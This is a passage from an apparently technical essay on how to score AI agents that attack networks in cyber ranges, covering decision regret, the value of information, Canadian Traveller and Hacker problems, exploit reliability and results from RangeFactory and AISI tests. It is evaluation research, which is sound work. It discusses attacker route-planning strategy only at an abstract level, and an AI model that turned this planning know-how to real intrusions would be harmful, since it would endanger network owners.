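He finds it more natural to describe different kinds of attackers by their budgets and ask how likely each is to reach the target. This objective needs neither a reward for success nor a cost for giving up, and it still works when success is impossible in some networks. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) makes a similar case for planning in general, where an agent often can't avoid situations with no way to the goal because actions fail or resources run out.

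For scoring AI agents, the choice between a budget and expected cost should follow the rules of the test. An evaluator who stops each run after a fixed number of steps and reports the success rate is using a budget, as Liu and colleagues do. An evaluator who lets every agent finish and compares the resources used is closer to expected cost. The agent needs to know which applies. In the example network, the agent should try A if it has a budget of 6 and scan if it has no limit, so an evaluator who keeps the limit secret can't tell a poor decision from a wrong guess about the rules.

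## Regret: separating missing information from bad decisions

When every agent runs until it reaches the target, an evaluator can compare its average cost with both the hindsight optimum, which in the example network is 6 wherever the flaw is, and the information-relative optimum, which is 7. An agent that always tries A first averages 7.2, which is 1.2 above the hindsight optimum. Only 0.2 of that comes from its choice of policy, because no agent could have averaged less than 7.

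### Splitting the excess

The same subtraction works for any collection of networks. Let θ stand for one of the networks the agent might face and *p*(θ) for its probability. *C*(π, θ) is the cost of following policy π in that network, and *H*(θ) is the cost of the hindsight-optimal route there. The policy's expected cost is the weighted average

*C*(π) = Σ *p*(θ) *C*(π, θ)

where the sum runs over all the networks. Fried, Shimony and colleagues (2012), in *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants*, use the same sum for a traveller whose map doesn't show which roads are blocked. They call each combination of open and blocked roads a "weather" and average the policy's cost over every possible weather.

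Let *H* be the average of *H*(θ) with the same weights, and let *V* be the information-relative optimum, the lowest achievable *C*(π). Subtracting *V* and adding it back gives

*C*(π) − *H* = [*C*(π) − *V*] + [*V* − *H*]

The left side is the agent's average excess over the hindsight-optimal cost. The first bracket is its decision regret, the part it could have avoided by choosing a better policy. The second bracket is the information gap, the part that even the best policy incurs because it has to discover the network. In the example, the split looks like this:

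| First action | Expected cost | Average excess | Decision regret | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 7 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Try A | 7.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Try B | 8.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Decision regret can't be negative because *V* is the lowest expected cost available. The information gap can't be negative either, because even the best policy costs at least *H*(θ) in every network, so its average cost is at least *H*. The gap is zero only if one policy matches the shortest route in every network the agent might face. That happens when a free scan reveals everything, or when the unknown details don't affect the route.

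Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove the same identity for agents that learn by trial and error in settings they can only partly observe. They call the second part "irreducible" regret. Their proof compares the agent in each setting with the best policy it could have followed there given what it can observe. Although that policy is limited by what the agent can observe, this standard is the same as full knowledge in the example network, because an agent that doesn't know where the flaw is can still try A first. If the flaw is in A, the agent takes exactly the route that a fully informed intruder would take.

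The two-part split is complete here because the network determines the result of every attempt. If attempts can also fail by chance, the luck gap is the extra amount an intruder could save by foreseeing those failures.

### The price of perfect information

Decision theorists already had a name for the information gap. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits Raiffa and Schlaifer with the expected value of perfect information, which measures what someone gains by resolving all uncertainty before making a decision:

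EVPI = ∫ max *u*(ψ, θ) *f*(θ) dθ − max ∫ *u*(ψ, θ) *f*(θ) dθ

Here ψ is the action, θ is the true state of the world, *f*(θ) is its probability density, and *u* is the utility of the result. In the first term, the decision-maker learns θ before picking the best action, while in the second they must pick one action for all values of θ. If θ is the network, ψ is a policy, and *u* is minus the cost, then the first term is −*H* and the second is −*V*, so their difference is the information gap, *V* − *H*.

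The gap is the most that a perfectly rational agent should give up for a complete map before it starts, in whatever unit the evaluator uses to measure routes. In the example, the map is worth 1.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) applies the same quantity to public health. If a government must choose between transport policies without knowing exactly how harmful air pollution is, the expected value of perfect information is the most that further research could be worth. The guide also calculates the value of a specific study that would reduce the uncertainty without removing it, and subtracts the study's cost to decide whether to run it. A scan plays the same role for the intruder. An agent that skips the scan and tries A has a decision regret of 0.2, which is the scan's net saving.

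The value of the map depends on what other ways the agent has to get the same information. Without a scan, the agent's best policy is to try A first, at an average cost of 7.2, and the map is worth 1.2. With a scan of cost *s*, the map is worth the smaller of *s* and 1.2, because the scan reveals the same thing. *The Value of Sequential Information* (1975) makes the general point that when a decision-maker can buy information piece by piece, the value of information depends on the prices of all the pieces. An evaluator who changes the cost of scanning therefore changes the information gap, even if the networks stay the same.

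Running an agent with and without the map measures the information gap only if the agent decides perfectly in both cases. An agent that normally tries A first improves from 7.2 to 6 when it gets the map, a gain of 1.2, because the map removes its decision regret as well as the information gap. An agent that scans out of habit, even when it already knows the answer, stays at 7 with or without the map. Similarly, part of the best agent's improvement in Liu and colleagues' tests may have come from hints that spared it decisions it would have made badly.

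### What average excess can rank

The information gap contains no term for the agent's own policy, so it is the same for every agent. Suppose two agents follow policies π₁ and π₂ on the same distribution of networks. The difference between their average excesses is

[*C*(π₁) − *H*] − [*C*(π₂) − *H*] = *C*(π₁) − *C*(π₂)

and the difference between their decision regrets is

[*C*(π₁) − *V*] − [*C*(π₂) − *V*] = *C*(π₁) − *C*(π₂)

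Average excess therefore ranks agents in the same order as decision regret, so an evaluator who only wants the ranking doesn't need to compute *V*, which can be very hard. Plain average cost also gives the same order, and it doesn't require the shortest routes. Subtracting *H*(θ) from each run's cost is still useful when agents have faced different random draws from one distribution, because it usually removes some of the noise caused by differences in network difficulty.

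The best achievable average is the same for every agent only if the agents start with the same information and have the same actions available at the same costs. If one agent has a scanner and another doesn't, their best achievable averages are 7 and 7.2. Trying A first then gives the agent with the scanner a decision regret of 0.2 and the other agent none, although both have an average excess of 1.2.

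The ranking also holds only for the average over the whole distribution. In a single network, the excess is as follows:

| Location of the flaw | Probability | Excess if the agent scans | Excess if the agent tries A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host A | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Host B | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |

An evaluator who tests both agents on one randomly drawn network has a 70% chance of concluding that the worse policy is better. Testing on more networks reduces this chance slowly, because a difference of 0.2 is small compared with the difference between 0 and 4. With ten independent draws, the agent that tries A first still has the lower average excess about 38% of the time, and with a hundred draws about 11% of the time.

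Comparing results from different ranges is riskier, because more runs don't correct the error. Suppose a second range has the same hosts and costs, but the flaw is in A with probability 0.9. The best policy there is to try A at once, for an average cost of 6.4, so the information gap is only 0.4. An agent that scans first has an average excess of 1.0 on both ranges. No agent can do better on average on the original range, but on the second, 0.6 of the excess is decision regret. If the evaluator compares average excess, this agent on the second range will also wrongly rank above an agent that tries A first on the original range. Its average excess is lower (1.0 versus 1.2), but its decision regret is higher (0.6 versus 0.2).

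This doesn't rule out test suites with several ranges. If every agent runs on every range and the evaluator weights the ranges identically for all agents, the suite has one information gap and the ranking is still correct. Problems arise when agents have run on different ranges, or when the evaluator compares one agent's results across ranges to see where it is weakest. A large average excess on one range may mean only that this range hides more information.

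Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show what can go wrong when a training method ignores this. Methods that choose an agent's practice settings commonly pick those with the highest regret relative to a policy that is optimal for that setting. Suppose some settings are T-shaped mazes in which the agent can't tell which arm leads to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns -1, so the agent averages 0 by guessing. An agent that knew the maze would earn 1, so the regret is 1.0 and practice can't reduce it. The other settings are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, where the regret is at most 0.9 and the agent can learn to remove it. The method keeps choosing the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. A developer could make the same mistake by using average excess to decide which practice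 networks an intrusion agent most needs to work on.

### Why ratios can reverse the ranking

Evaluators often prefer a ratio to a difference, because a score between 0 and 1 is easy to read and puts small and large networks on one scale. A natural choice is to divide the shortest cost by the agent's actual cost in each run and average the results. In the example, an agent that scans first always scores 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.857. An agent that tries A first scores 1 when the flaw is in A and 6 ÷ 10 when it is in B:

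0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

The agent with the higher average cost gets the higher score. This wrong ranking isn't due to sampling error, because 0.88 and 0.857 are the averages over unlimited runs, so running more tests would only make the evaluator more confident in it.

The reversal happens because the ratio shrinks large losses, which makes gambling on A look better than it is. Compared with scanning, trying A costs 1 less when it works and 3 more when it fails, so a failure loses three times what a success saves. On the ratio scale, a success raises the score by about 0.143 and a failure lowers it by about 0.257, so a failure counts only about 1.8 times as much as a success.

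If the flaw is in A with probability *p*, trying A first has a mean ratio of *p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 0.4*p*. This exceeds scanning's 6 ÷ 7 when *p* is above 9 ÷ 14, or about 0.643, but scanning has the lower expected cost until *p* reaches 0.75. Between 0.643 and 0.75, a range that includes the example's 0.7, the worse policy therefore has the higher mean ratio. A developer who trained an agent to maximise the mean ratio would teach it to skip a scan that would lower its expected cost.

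Turning the ratio upside down is not a general remedy. Dividing actual cost by shortest cost gives the right order in the example, with averages of 1.167 for scanning and 1.2 for trying A, where lower is better. But that is only because the shortest cost is 6 in both networks. Suppose the final hop costs 12 from B and still costs 2 from A. The shortest route then costs 6 if the flaw is in A and 16 if it is in B. Both policies have to pay for the longer hop, so scanning is still better by 0.2, at 10.0 against 10.2. The ratios now give the opposite answer:

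| First action | Flaw in A | Flaw in B | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 7 ÷ 6 | 17 ÷ 16 | 1.135 |
| Try A | 6 ÷ 6 | 20 ÷ 16 | 1.075 |

Dividing by the length of the shortest path gives each extra unit more weight in networks with short routes. Trying A does well in those networks and badly in networks with longer routes, where the ratio makes its losses look small.

An evaluator who wants a ratio can average the costs first and divide afterwards. In the original example, this gives 6 ÷ 7, or 0.857, for scanning and 6 ÷ 7.2, or 0.833, for trying A, which is the correct order. The numerator is the same for every agent, so the division can't change the ranking. The information-relative optimum, if known, is a better numerator than the shortest cost. Scanning then scores 1, trying A scores 0.97, and a score below 1 always means that a better policy was available.

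### Ten hosts that look alike

The information gap can be several times as large as the route, much more than a gap of 1 on a route of length 6. Suppose the agent faces ten hosts that no scan can tell apart. Exactly one is open to attack, and each is equally likely to be that one. An intruder who knows the network needs one attempt, while the agent has to try the hosts one by one until it finds the open one.

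Whatever order the agent chooses, the open host is equally likely to be first, second or tenth in that order, so the average number of attempts is

(1 + 2 + … + 10) ÷ 10 = 5.5

No policy can do better, and every policy that never repeats an attempt does equally well. The information gap is 4.5 attempts, so an agent that averages 4.5 attempts more than the hindsight-optimal route has made no mistakes. With *n* hosts the gap is (*n* − 1) ÷ 2, which grows without limit as *n* increases, while the hindsight-optimal route is always one attempt long.

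An agent that forgets which hosts it has tried and picks one at random each time needs ten attempts on average. Its average excess over the shortest route is nine attempts, of which 4.5 are decision regret and 4.5 are the information gap. An evaluator who compared it only with the shortest route would count all nine as wasted, although a flawless agent would have saved only 4.5 of them on average.

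The mean ratio does even worse in this network. The shortest number of attempts divided by the actual number averages about 0.29 for the agent that never repeats an attempt and about 0.26 for the forgetful agent. The forgetful agent uses nearly twice as many attempts but scores almost the same, because the lucky runs in which either agent finds the open host at once dominate the average. An evaluator who didn't know that 0.29 was the maximum would also think both agents were poor.

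The ten-host network can also be used to measure the value of a hint. Jackson and colleagues call the value of learning one uncertain quantity, while the others stay unknown, the expected value of partial perfect information. If a hint tells the agent which half of the hosts contains the open one, a careful agent needs (1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 3 attempts on average instead of 5.5. The hint saves it 2.5 attempts and leaves a gap of 2 between its average and the single attempt needed with full knowledge. The forgetful agent improves from ten attempts to five, which is twice the saving, so a large improvement after a hint doesn't by itself show that an agent uses information well.

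### The Canadian Traveller

All these averages rely on known probabilities. Computer scientists have also studied how badly missing information can hurt when the probabilities are unknown. In the Canadian Traveller Problem, which Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1991, a traveller has a map showing every road and its length, but some of the roads are blocked. The traveller learns that a road is blocked only on reaching one of its ends.

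*Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) defines the usual measure of success, the competitive ratio, as the distance the traveller covers divided by the distance an omniscient traveller would have covered on the same map. Researchers judge a strategy by its highest ratio over all maps with at most *k* blocked roads.

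Hahn and Xefteris (2023), in *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited*, credit Westphal with the main results. No deterministic strategy, meaning one that never makes random choices, can guarantee a ratio below 2*k* + 1, and Westphal found a simple strategy that achieves 2*k* + 1. He also proved that strategies that make random choices can't guarantee a ratio below *k* + 1.

Suppose a map has *k* + 1 separate roads of length 1 to the destination, all but one blocked just before the end. A deterministic traveller tries the roads in a predictable order, so an opponent can leave only the last one open. The traveller then goes almost to the end of *k* roads and back before taking the open one, a total of about 2*k* + 1. If the traveller chooses the order at random, the opponent can't know which road will come last. The traveller then meets *k* ÷ 2 blocked roads on average, which brings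 the average total to *k* + 1. With nine blocked roads, the ratios of distance travelled to the shortest open route are 19 and 10. Hahn and Xefteris report that a randomised strategy achieves *k* + 1 whenever the possible routes share no intermediate points, as on this map.

The best possible ratio depends heavily on the layout. On a single loop it is at most 3, however many roads are blocked. Chernyshev and colleagues prove that on solid grids of equal-length streets it grows in proportion to the square root of *k*. They also examine the obvious strategy of always following the shortest route not yet known to be blocked. In one of their examples, the start and the destination are three streets apart near the centre of a square grid. The traveller meets one blocked street after another and keeps going the same way in search of a gap, covering 2(*k* − 1) + 3 streets when five would have been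 enough. On grids this strategy's worst ratio therefore grows at least in proportion to *k*. These results give a worst-case counterpart of the split between information gap and decision regret, because no strategy can avoid growth with the square root of *k* on a grid, while the faster growth comes from this strategy's decisions.

A worst-case ratio is still the wrong score for an evaluator who knows how likely each network is. In the example network, the worst ratio is 7 ÷ 6 for scanning first and 10 ÷ 6 for trying A first. These ratios don't depend on the probabilities, so scanning first would score better even if the flaw were in A 99% of the time. Trying A first would then have an average path length of 6.04, compared with 7 for scanning first.

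### The Canadian Hacker

Hoffmann noticed that an intruder is in a similar position to the traveller if they have a map of the connections but don't know which exploits will work. He named this version the Canadian Hacker Problem. Each hop has a cost and a probability of being blocked, and the intruder may try it only once.

The intruder's problem differs from the traveller's in two ways. First, the intruder has to attempt a hop to learn whether it is blocked, whereas the traveller only has to reach the start of the road. Second, the traveller is always in one place, but the intruder holds a growing set of hosts and can continue from any of them, so it doesn't have to backtrack after a failure.

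When a route is blocked, the traveller covers the distance to the blockage twice, once in each direction, while the intruder covers it once but also spends effort on the failed attempt. The intruder therefore does better when the approach is long and the blocked hop takes little effort to try. On the map of *k* + 1 separate roads, *k* of them blocked, the intruder's worst ratio to the full-knowledge shortest path is about *k* + 1 instead of 2*k* + 1. If it tries the roads in random order, its average ratio is *k* ÷ 2 + 1 instead of *k* + 1. For nine blocked routes, the worst and average ratios are 10 and 5.5 for the intruder, compared with 19 and 10 for the traveller.

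The intruder does worse than the traveller when the blocked hops start at the foothold. In the ten-host network, a traveller at the foothold would see which of the ten roads was open and match the shortest route every time. The intruder has to try the hops to find the open one, which takes 5.5 attempts on average. An evaluator therefore can't use 2*k* + 1 or *k* + 1 as a ready-made allowance for what an intrusion agent didn't know.

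Hoffmann's basic version also treats the hops as independent, so a failure on one doesn't change the odds of success on the others. In the ten-host network, however, each failure makes the remaining hosts more likely to be open, and in the example network a failure on A proves that the flaw is in B. Both networks belong to a more general version that he calls the Partially Observable Canadian Hacker Problem, in which the success of each hop depends on hidden details of the hosts and several hops may depend on the same detail. The intruder can also spend effort on scans that reveal some of those details before attempting a hop.

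## Exploits that work only some of the time

In the example network, an attempt on the host with the flaw always succeeds. Real exploits are less dependable, so a failure doesn't prove that the flaw is elsewhere. An attempt can fail for three reasons:

- The host lacks the flaw. Repeating the attempt is pointless because it will fail every time.
- The host has the flaw but the exploit is unreliable, perhaps because it depends on timing. Repeating it can help.
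- The exploit would have worked, but the agent carried it out badly, for example with a wrong setting. Repeating it helps only if the agent does something differently.

The agent often can't tell which of these happened. Its best next action and a fair score both depend on how likely each possibility is.

### The apply-once rule

In Hoffmann's hidden-network model, as in the example network, an exploit fails only if the flaw it targets is missing. He allows for exceptions when the outcome depends on which programs are running at that moment, or on other details no reasonable model could include. He considers these exceptions infrequent but gives no measurements.

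Hidden configurations make planning slow, so a modeller may leave them out and give each exploit a fixed probability of success. In Hoffmann's example, an exploit has a probability of 0.3 because 30% of the hosts that look the same to a scan have the right configuration. This is accurate for a single attempt. But if the model makes a new random draw for every attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and an intruder who never stops is certain to get in. In reality, all ten attempts would fail on a host with the wrong configuration, so the probability of success is still 30%.

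Hoffmann's remedy is an apply-once rule, which lets the intruder try each exploit at most once on each host. The model must then track which attempts remain. Without the rule, an evaluator would calculate that an exploit with a cost of 4 and a success probability of 0.3 gains control of the host at an average cost of 4 ÷ 0.3, or about 13.3. In fact, the exploit would never work on 70% of these hosts, however many times the intruder tried it.

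When an exploit really is unreliable, the rule causes the opposite error, because it forbids retries that could work. A single success rate isn't enough to tell which error is the greater danger. An exploit that works on 30% of first attempts may always work on 30% of hosts and never on the rest, or it may work 30% of the time on every host. Retrying on hosts where the first attempt failed would distinguish the two, since retries would never work in the first case and would work 30% of the time in the second.

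### Leaving the right host

Suppose the example network has no scan, and an attempt on the host with the flaw works 80% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. Everything else is unchanged, including the 0.7 probability that the flaw is in A.

It tries A and fails. There are two ways this could happen. The flaw is in A and the exploit failed by chance, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or the flaw is in B, which has probability 0.3. The agent's belief in A therefore falls to 0.14 ÷ 0.44, or 0.318. Multiplying each host's probability by 0.8 gives the chance that the next attempt works:

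| Attempts so far | Belief that the flaw is in A | Next attempt on A works | Next attempt on B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.240 |
| A failed | 0.318 | 0.255 | 0.545 |
| A and B failed | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.240 |

The agent should switch to B, which is more than twice as likely to work. In 14% of all runs, however, this means leaving the correct host. An evaluator with the map might mark it as a mistake to give up on the right route after one failure, although the agent made the best decision available.

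Under the apply-once rule, the agent would have to stop after one failure on each host, so it would miss the target in 20% of runs, even though there is always a way in through one of the hosts.

### Blackwell's rule

Search theory has a general answer to the question of when to switch. In its standard problem, an object lies in one of several boxes, and a look in the right box may miss it. Ross, in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop*, calls the chance of such a miss the overlook probability. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the solution to David Blackwell, whose result Matula reported in 1964, and to Black, who found it independently. To minimize the expected cost, the searcher should always choose the box with the highest value of

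*p* × *q* ÷ *t*

Here *p* is the current probability that the object is in the box, *q* is the chance that a look finds the object if it is there, and *t* is the cost of the look. The rule picks the look with the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

Lidbetter presents Black's graphical proof, which plots the probability of having found the object against the cost spent so far and joins the points with straight lines. Each look adds one segment, whose slope is the chance that this look is the one that finds the object, divided by its cost. Every search that is sure to eventually find the object uses the same segments, but their order can differ. The area above the line equals the expected cost minus an amount that is the same for every order, so the best order minimizes this area by putting the steepest segments first. The searcher can always follow this order because each further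 look in the same box adds a flatter segment than the one before.

In the example, both hosts have the same reliability and attempt cost, so under the rule the agent tries whichever host is currently more likely to have the flaw, which means alternating between A and B. As Lidbetter notes, when all boxes are equally reliable, one failed look in each returns the probabilities to their starting values. The final hop doesn't affect the choice, because the agent makes it from the same host whatever order it follows.

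In each round, the agent tries A once and, if that fails, tries B once. A round succeeds with probability 0.8. On average, the agent makes 0.5 attempts in failed rounds and 1.3 in the successful one, or 1.8 in total. The information-relative optimum is therefore 4 × 1.8 + 2 = 9.2. Repeating A once before trying B raises this figure to 9.71, so that decision has a regret of 0.51.

Small changes to the numbers can make repetition right:

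- If the exploits work only 50% of the time, the belief in A after one failure is still 0.538, and the agent should try A again. Repeating A is right whenever the reliability is below about 57%.
- If the initial belief in A is 0.9, one failure lowers it only to 0.643, so A is again the better choice.
- If an attempt on B costs 10 instead of 4, A offers a higher chance of success per unit of cost even after the failure.

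An evaluator therefore can't penalize every repeated attempt, or every early switch, without knowing these quantities.

Blackwell's rule also assumes that the object is in exactly one box, that the searcher knows how reliable each look is, and that one miss doesn't make another more likely when the object is there. An agent trying an unfamiliar exploit may not know how reliable it is. Hall (1976), in *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities*, gives conditions under which a similar rule stays optimal when the overlook probabilities are themselves random. The assumption about repeated misses is doubtful for an agent that makes the same mistake each time, because its second attempt may fail for the same reason as its first.

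### Two kinds of hindsight

Unreliable exploits matter even to an intruder who knows the whole network. Suppose two routes lead to a target. Each attempt on Route 1 costs 4 and works half the time, and after a success the final hop costs 2. Route 2 always works and costs 9. The intruder knows all this but not which attempts will succeed.

Route 1 takes two attempts on average, so its expected cost is 4 × 2 + 2 = 10. Trying it once and switching to Route 2 if it fails costs 6 half the time and 13 the other half, for an average of 9.5. Taking Route 2 from the start is best, at 9.

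If the intruder also knows in advance how each attempt will turn out, it takes Route 1 when the first attempt would work, for a total of 6. Otherwise Route 1 would total at least 10, so it takes Route 2 for 9. Its average total is 7.5. Someone who judges an agent with this second kind of hindsight will find that Route 2 was the wrong choice in half the runs, even though no one could have chosen better beforehand.

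The luck gap is the difference between these two informed intruders, here 9 − 7.5 = 1.5. In the earlier split, *H* was the average cost of the hindsight-optimal route. When attempts can fail by chance, let *H* be the lowest expected cost for an intruder who knows the network but not the outcomes, and let *L* be the average cost for one who knows both. The agent's average excess over *L* is then

*C*(π) − *L* = [*C*(π) − *V*] + [*V* − *H*] + [*H* − *L*]

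The three brackets are the decision regret, the information gap and the luck gap. The results for the two networks are:

| Network and policy | Expected cost | Decision regret | Information gap | Luck gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes: take Route 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Two routes: try Route 1 once, then take Route 2 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Two routes: repeat Route 1 until it works | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
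| Hosts A and B: alternate | 9.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Hosts A and B: repeat A once, then follow Blackwell's rule | 9.71 | 0.51 | 2.2 | 0 |

The luck gap is zero for hosts A and B, even though every attempt on them can fail by chance. An intruder who knows where the flaw is needs 1.25 attempts on average, for a total of 7. Knowing in advance that the first attempt will fail and the second will work saves no attempts, because the flawed host is the only way in and the intruder has to make the failed attempt before the successful one. The luck gap measures what foresight is worth on average, not how lucky a particular run was, so an agent that gets in through A on its first attempt has been lucky even though the gap is zero.

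Neither gap depends on the agent's policy, so average cost still ranks agents correctly when they face the same networks and have equally reliable exploits. Single runs are a poorer guide than before. An agent that gambles on Route 1 finishes at a cost of 6 in half its runs. Unless the evaluator corrects statistically for luck, those runs look better than the 9 of an agent that chooses correctly.

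*H* is easy to compute if every exploit has a fixed reliability and the intruder can retry without limit. A failure leaves the intruder in the same position as before, so its best move is to try the same exploit again. A hop with attempt cost *c* and reliability *q* therefore takes *c* ÷ *q* on average, and the evaluator can run Dijkstra's algorithm with these weights.

This shortcut fails if the odds get worse with each attempt. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026), in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*, study attackers whose chance of success on a step may fall after each failure and who lose access to the step after a set number of tries. Such an attacker may try one route twice, move to another and later return to the first. Tan and colleagues prove that, if the graph consists of parts joined end to end or side by side, an attacker can do best by giving each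 available step a number, called an index, and always trying the step with the highest index, without a full plan for every possible series of successes and failures.

In one example, a safe step takes 2.5 units of time and always works. The alternative is a step that takes 1 unit, always works and opens up 20 further attempts, each of which takes 0.1 units and has a 10% chance of success. The attacker's score falls with time and can be read as the chance of reaching the target before the defender notices. An attacker who values the 20 attempts as separate routes, as though each needed its own opening step, chooses the safe step and scores 0.082. The best attacker takes the opening step once, makes as many attempts as necessary and scores 0.177.

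A falling success rate can also represent doubt about whether a host has the flaw, since each failure makes the flaw less likely. But in this model, a failure changes the odds only for the step that failed, so the model can't represent the example network, where a failure on A raises the chance of success on B from 0.24 to 0.545.

### Where the probabilities come from

Simulators can combine a hidden flaw with an unreliable exploit. In Schwartz's simulator, an exploit works only if the target runs the vulnerable service, the intruder can reach it and a random draw succeeds. An attempt is hopeless if either of the first two conditions is unmet, but worth repeating if only the draw failed.

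The probabilities used in the draw have a weaker basis. The defaults in Schwartz's thesis are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their frequencies follow the complexity scores of the ten most common exploits of 2017 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating security flaws. Schwartz assigns 0.8 to high complexity and 0.2 to low. This looks like a mistake, because a more complex attack should be less likely to work.

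Even with the order corrected, the score does not measure reliability alone. Schwartz describes it as reflecting how hard it is to find a vulnerable machine, how likely the exploit is to work and how much skill it takes. These correspond closely to the three reasons for failure, and the simulator combines them into a single chance of success and lets the agent try repeatedly. It also counts the rarity of vulnerable machines twice, because it separately checks whether the service is present.

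Simon and colleagues adapted this simulator and set the success probability of every exploit to 0.9, a number they did not measure. They argue that real exploits sometimes fail because of timing, system state or defensive measures, and that an agent should learn to recognize such failures and try again. This is a sensible aim for training, but an evaluator needs to set the probability more carefully because it can determine which action is best. In the two-route network, raising it from 50% to 60% makes Route 1 the better choice.

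Core Security's success statistic has more evidence behind it, since it records how often an exploit has worked on hosts with similar visible settings. Hoffmann proposes using it as a probability instead of adding it to the cost. Sarraute and colleagues took a similar approach in a planner that gives each action a probability of success and an expected cost, and they report that it handles several hundred hosts and exploits. However, the statistic combines failures on hosts that lack the flaw with failures due to chance, so it can't show how much a retry is worth.

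Feedback after a failure also affects the best average cost. In Simon and colleagues' simulator, the agent learns whether an action succeeded or ended in a connection error, a permission error or an undefined error. The type of error can partly reveal why the action failed. If a failed attempt in the example network always revealed whether the host had the flaw, the agent would know where the flaw was after its first attempt, and the best average cost would fall from 9.2 to 8.2. An evaluator who computes the reference without this feedback therefore sets too easy a standard for agents that receive it.

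### Failed attempts in RangeFactory

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how often an AI agent fails when a working attack should exist. The paper's system builds cyber ranges by linking machines whose weaknesses it has already tested one at a time. Before accepting a range, the system has an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attack three machines in a row. The agent receives the procedures that worked on the separate machines, so it doesn't have to discover the weaknesses itself.

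In one test, 190 ranges passed the checks that their machines and services were running properly. The results of the attacks were:

| Result | Ranges |
|---|---|
| Completed on the first attempt | 89 |
| Failed in execution, then completed after a diagnosed retry | 31 |
| Failed in execution and not completed on retry | 46 |
| Failed because the linked machines conflicted | 24 |

A procedure that works on a machine by itself may not work inside a range, for instance because a network rule blocks a connection it needs. Such a conflict is like a missing flaw in that repeating the procedure won't help. The system recreated 21 of the 24 conflicts in its next batch of ranges when it had no record of them, and eight when it did.

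The 77 execution failures are harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues use this category when the range appears sound, the agent stops short of the goal and no repeatable conflict explains why, so it can include both bad luck and poor execution. The agent recovered 14 of the 77 when it got 100 more turns without a diagnosis, and 31 when it got the same budget plus feedback from a second agent that had examined the failure. If chance alone had caused the failures, the feedback should have made no difference, so some of them must have come from how the agent carried out the attack. The 14 recoveries without feedback may not have been luck either, because an agent with more turns can also notice and correct its own mistakes.

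Given these figures, 80% also seems a plausible reliability for the example. Excluding the 24 conflicts, the agent completed 54% of ranges on its first attempt. If the three machines were equally hard and their outcomes independent, its success rate would be about 81% per machine. The real rates probably vary a good deal between machines.

Jiang and colleagues also gave another model, Kimi-K3, 150 ranges that the DeepSeek agent had failed to complete, with the same materials and budget. Kimi-K3 completed 12 of them. DeepSeek might have completed some of these on a second try, so the difference between the models may not explain all 12. But an evaluator who had removed every step that DeepSeek failed to carry out would have left usable routes off the map.

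### Luck or skill

Evaluators have no obvious way to score an agent for its own unreliability. If an agent carries out an exploit correctly 80% of the time, a failure on a particular run is bad luck in the sense that the agent usually does better. But another agent might succeed 95% of the time on the same host, and the difference between those rates reflects skill. An evaluator who attributed every execution failure to luck would miss much of what they want to know.

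If the score is meant to judge the agent's choice of route rather than its overall ability, the evaluator should use the agent's own success rates, because a sensible agent takes its own limits into account. The expected costs of the graph's edges then vary between agents, and so can the best route. In the two-route network, Route 1 has an expected cost of 4 ÷ *q* + 2 for an agent that succeeds with probability *q* on each attempt. This is below Route 2's expected cost of 9 when *q* is above 4 ÷ 7, or about 0.57. An agent with an 80% success rate should therefore take Route 1, at an expected cost of 7, while one with a 50% success rate should take Route 2.

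Suppose the evaluator uses the 80% rate as the reference for both agents. The agent with the 50% rate is right to take Route 2, but it still ends up 2 above the reference, entirely because of a shortfall in skill. If it instead retries Route 1 until it succeeds, it averages 10, which is 3 above the reference, with 2 from the same shortfall and 1 from decision regret. If the evaluator reports the two parts separately, a developer can see whether to improve the agent's execution or its judgement.

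Using only an agent's own success rates can make rankings misleading, because an agent that can hardly carry out anything may have no decision regret at all. A common reference avoids this problem, but the evaluator must then choose whose success rates to use, such as those of a skilled human or the best agent tested so far.

Agent-specific rates also take many runs to measure. On the finished ranges, the share of runs in which the agent took over the first vulnerable machine varied from 44.3% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 73.8% for Kimi-K3. But Jiang and colleagues ran each model only once on each range with each level of information, so, as they note, the results don't show how much a model varies between runs. They add that runs would need to start from a standard foothold to show whether an agent struggles later because the steps are hard or because it has difficulty keeping track of a long attack.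 An evaluator could use the same design to estimate edge costs, by starting the agent many times just before a given hop and recording how often it succeeds and the cost of each attempt.

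## Why scoring by results can mark down sound decisions

Most evaluations of intrusion agents score what the agent achieved and ignore how well it chose. Results are easy to record and check automatically, but they also depend on where the flaws happened to be and whether each attempt happened to work. Most tests allow only a few runs, so an agent that chose well can easily score lower than one that chose badly.

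### How cyber ranges score a run

The simplest score is whether the agent reached the target. AISI reports this for The Last Ones, where the newer Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally capable models that finished nine between them would split them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

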